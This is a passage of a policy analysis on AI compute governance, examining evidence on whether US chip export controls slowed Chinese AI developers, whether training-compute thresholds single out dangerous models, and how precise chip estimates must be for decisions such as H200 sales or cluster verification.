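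Both sides of the debate over export controls cite DeepSeek. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes DeepSeek's use of the export-compliant H800 as an adjustment to rules that raised costs and uncertainty. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but cites DeepSeek as evidence that developers adapt. However, the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, with worse memory and slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's success with it is therefore evidence about a fairly mild restriction, and much weaker evidence about how a developer would fare with only H20s, or with no Nvidia chips at all.

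Other influences make the comparison harder still:

- China's government has its own policy on American chips. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, it encouraged a boycott of US devices after Washington approved sales of the H200. Some of the fall in purchases is therefore Beijing's doing.
- Developers can learn from a rival's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If this lets a company keep up with less compute, the controls could be working as intended on chips while the gap between models stays small.
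- Smuggling and foreign rentals mean that some companies never lost access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can check end users, detect diversion and block remote access, but don't themselves provide any way to do so.

An exact count of China's chips would remove only part of this uncertainty, because the delay caused by the controls also depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have had without them. Suppose the count came to 1.8 million H100e and leading developers quadruple their computing capacity every year. If Chinese companies would have had twice as much capacity without the controls, the controls have put them about six months behind. If they would have had four times as much, the delay is a year. Estimating the resulting delay in AI progress also requires knowing how far better methods can make up for missing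 chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) examines the performance gaps that the controls could create between chips, but a gap between chips doesn't translate directly into a gap between models.

A comparison between companies that lost access and similar companies that didn't could help. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for an earlier policy in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. In 2006, the US government drafted a list of 77 product categories with military uses that it planned to restrict for China. It dropped 18 after a review, and the final rule took effect in 2007. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Officials had considered restricting both sets of products, so the two groups of firms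 were more alike than importers and non-importers would have been.

The rule cut affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States by almost 90% of their earlier average, relative to the comparison group. But the same firms raised their R&D spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications on related technologies.

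These results are the best evidence that export controls can stimulate innovation in the target country, but they don't establish that the AI chip controls have backfired. Patents measure effort better than success, and a firm can patent more and still fall behind. The 2007 products may also have been easier to replace than advanced AI chips are, because the United States now also restricts the equipment for making them.

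A study of export controls on AI chips could compare developers that depended on Nvidia's H20 before it was banned in April 2025 with developers that already had enough Huawei chips. It would track each group's training compute, time between releases and test scores before and after the ban. Researchers would need to know each developer's chip holdings in early 2025. The developers, their cloud providers and Nvidia's distributors have this information, but very little of it is public. The sample would also be small, and the more affected developers could use models openly released by the less affected ones, which would hide some of the damage. The comparison would also miss any harm that both groups suffered equally.

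Reversing a policy can provide a second test of its effects. IAPS's *Compute Policy* dates the new US licensing policy for H200 exports to China to January 13, 2026. If Chinese companies had then bought many H200s, researchers could have looked for faster progress among the buyers. But Beijing discouraged purchases and Nvidia's legal sales were near zero, so the new policy did little to change the supply of chips.

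Trade data allow a stronger causal analysis, but of a narrower question. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) compared exports of restricted and unrestricted semiconductor products from January 2017 to August 2024 and found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21%. Over the same period, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, about $11.45 billion above the earlier annual average. The additional equipment could eventually help China make more of its own chips.

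Neither result measures AI progress. The 21% isn't a good measure of lost AI chips either, because it covers only direct exports from the United States, and nearly all advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. However, Bonnet and colleagues found that Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales of chips and equipment to China fell.

### Do compute thresholds single out the riskiest models?

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts the literature on compute thresholds into three camps. Some researchers support thresholds if governments design them well, some consider compute too poor a proxy for risk, and others would use compute only alongside more direct measures of risk.

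*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that training compute has practical advantages as a trigger for regulation, but it also describes limits. Models that handle text, images or sound need very different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability, and training compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that some harmful uses need very little compute. A threshold low enough to cover them would also burden many ordinary businesses and researchers.

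Even judging whether a threshold is above or below the leading models depends on uncertain counts of training compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier in March 2025. Epoch AI's list gives more than four times that for Grok-3, which xAI had released a month earlier.

Better counts would fix that error but wouldn't show whether the threshold works. Suppose that 20 of 200 new models are above the threshold, and that thorough testing would find 10 of the 200 dangerous.

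| | Dangerous models above the threshold | Dangerous models below it | Share of dangerous models caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold works well | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Threshold works badly | 3 | 7 | 30% |

A regulator with perfect compute figures for all 200 models would have the same list of 20 in both cases. The cases differ in their test results, which the law can skew. Reuel and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk, most of which the Commission will identify by their compute. If developers test the largest models far more thoroughly than the rest, they will find more evidence of danger above the compute threshold even if the models below it are just as dangerous.

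For a fair comparison, researchers would run the same tests for dangerous abilities on a random sample of models above and below the compute threshold, without telling the testers how much compute each model took. They could then see how many dangerous models the threshold misses, how many harmless ones it includes, and whether another trigger does better. The NeurIPS paper suggests triggers based on the organization instead of the model, or on compute and test results together.

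Government AI security institutes could run such a study if developers gave them access. But Reuel and colleagues warn that it is easier to show with a test that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, so the study's count of dangerous models would be a minimum. Two models with the same abilities can also pose different risks if one has a billion users and the other stays in a laboratory. Linking test results to real harm would require incident reports that identify the model involved, for small models as well as large ones.

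### How much precision policy needs

Rough estimates are enough for many decisions. The California report recommends using training compute, if at all, as a low-effort first filter. Wrongly including a model mainly leads to an unnecessary check, so a regulator can tolerate a fair amount of error by setting the threshold low.

The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia can tolerate even larger errors in the data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce a little under 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, since a thirtyfold increase could then be enough to match Nvidia's current output. But a tenfold increase would still leave Huawei below half of that output, so the general point that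 Huawei is far behind holds even if Epoch AI's estimate is far too low.

An official doesn't need better data to conclude that letting Nvidia sell China three million H200s, the number the Council on Foreign Relations considers, would matter a great deal. By peak speed, those chips equal 3 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026. Even if Huawei produced three times that, about 2.6 million, the sale would add more than a year of its output. If China's existing stock were also three times the central estimate, the sale would still increase it by more than half. Whether to allow the sale also depends on politics and on what Nvidia would do with the revenue.

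The Council on Foreign Relations makes a more specific but less robust claim that the sale would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If Huawei produced three times the expected output, it alone would nearly match the sale in 2026.

Inspectors couldn't verify an agreement to declare all large clusters using a national estimate that might be wrong by a factor of three. Suppose China declared 1.8 million H100e and an independent estimate gave the same number. With a threefold error, China might actually have 5.4 million, and the undeclared 3.6 million would be enough for 36 clusters of 100,000 H100e. Even a 10% error would leave enough for one. Inspectors would need records of individual chips and sites, because no realistic improvement in the national estimate would rule out a single cluster of that size.
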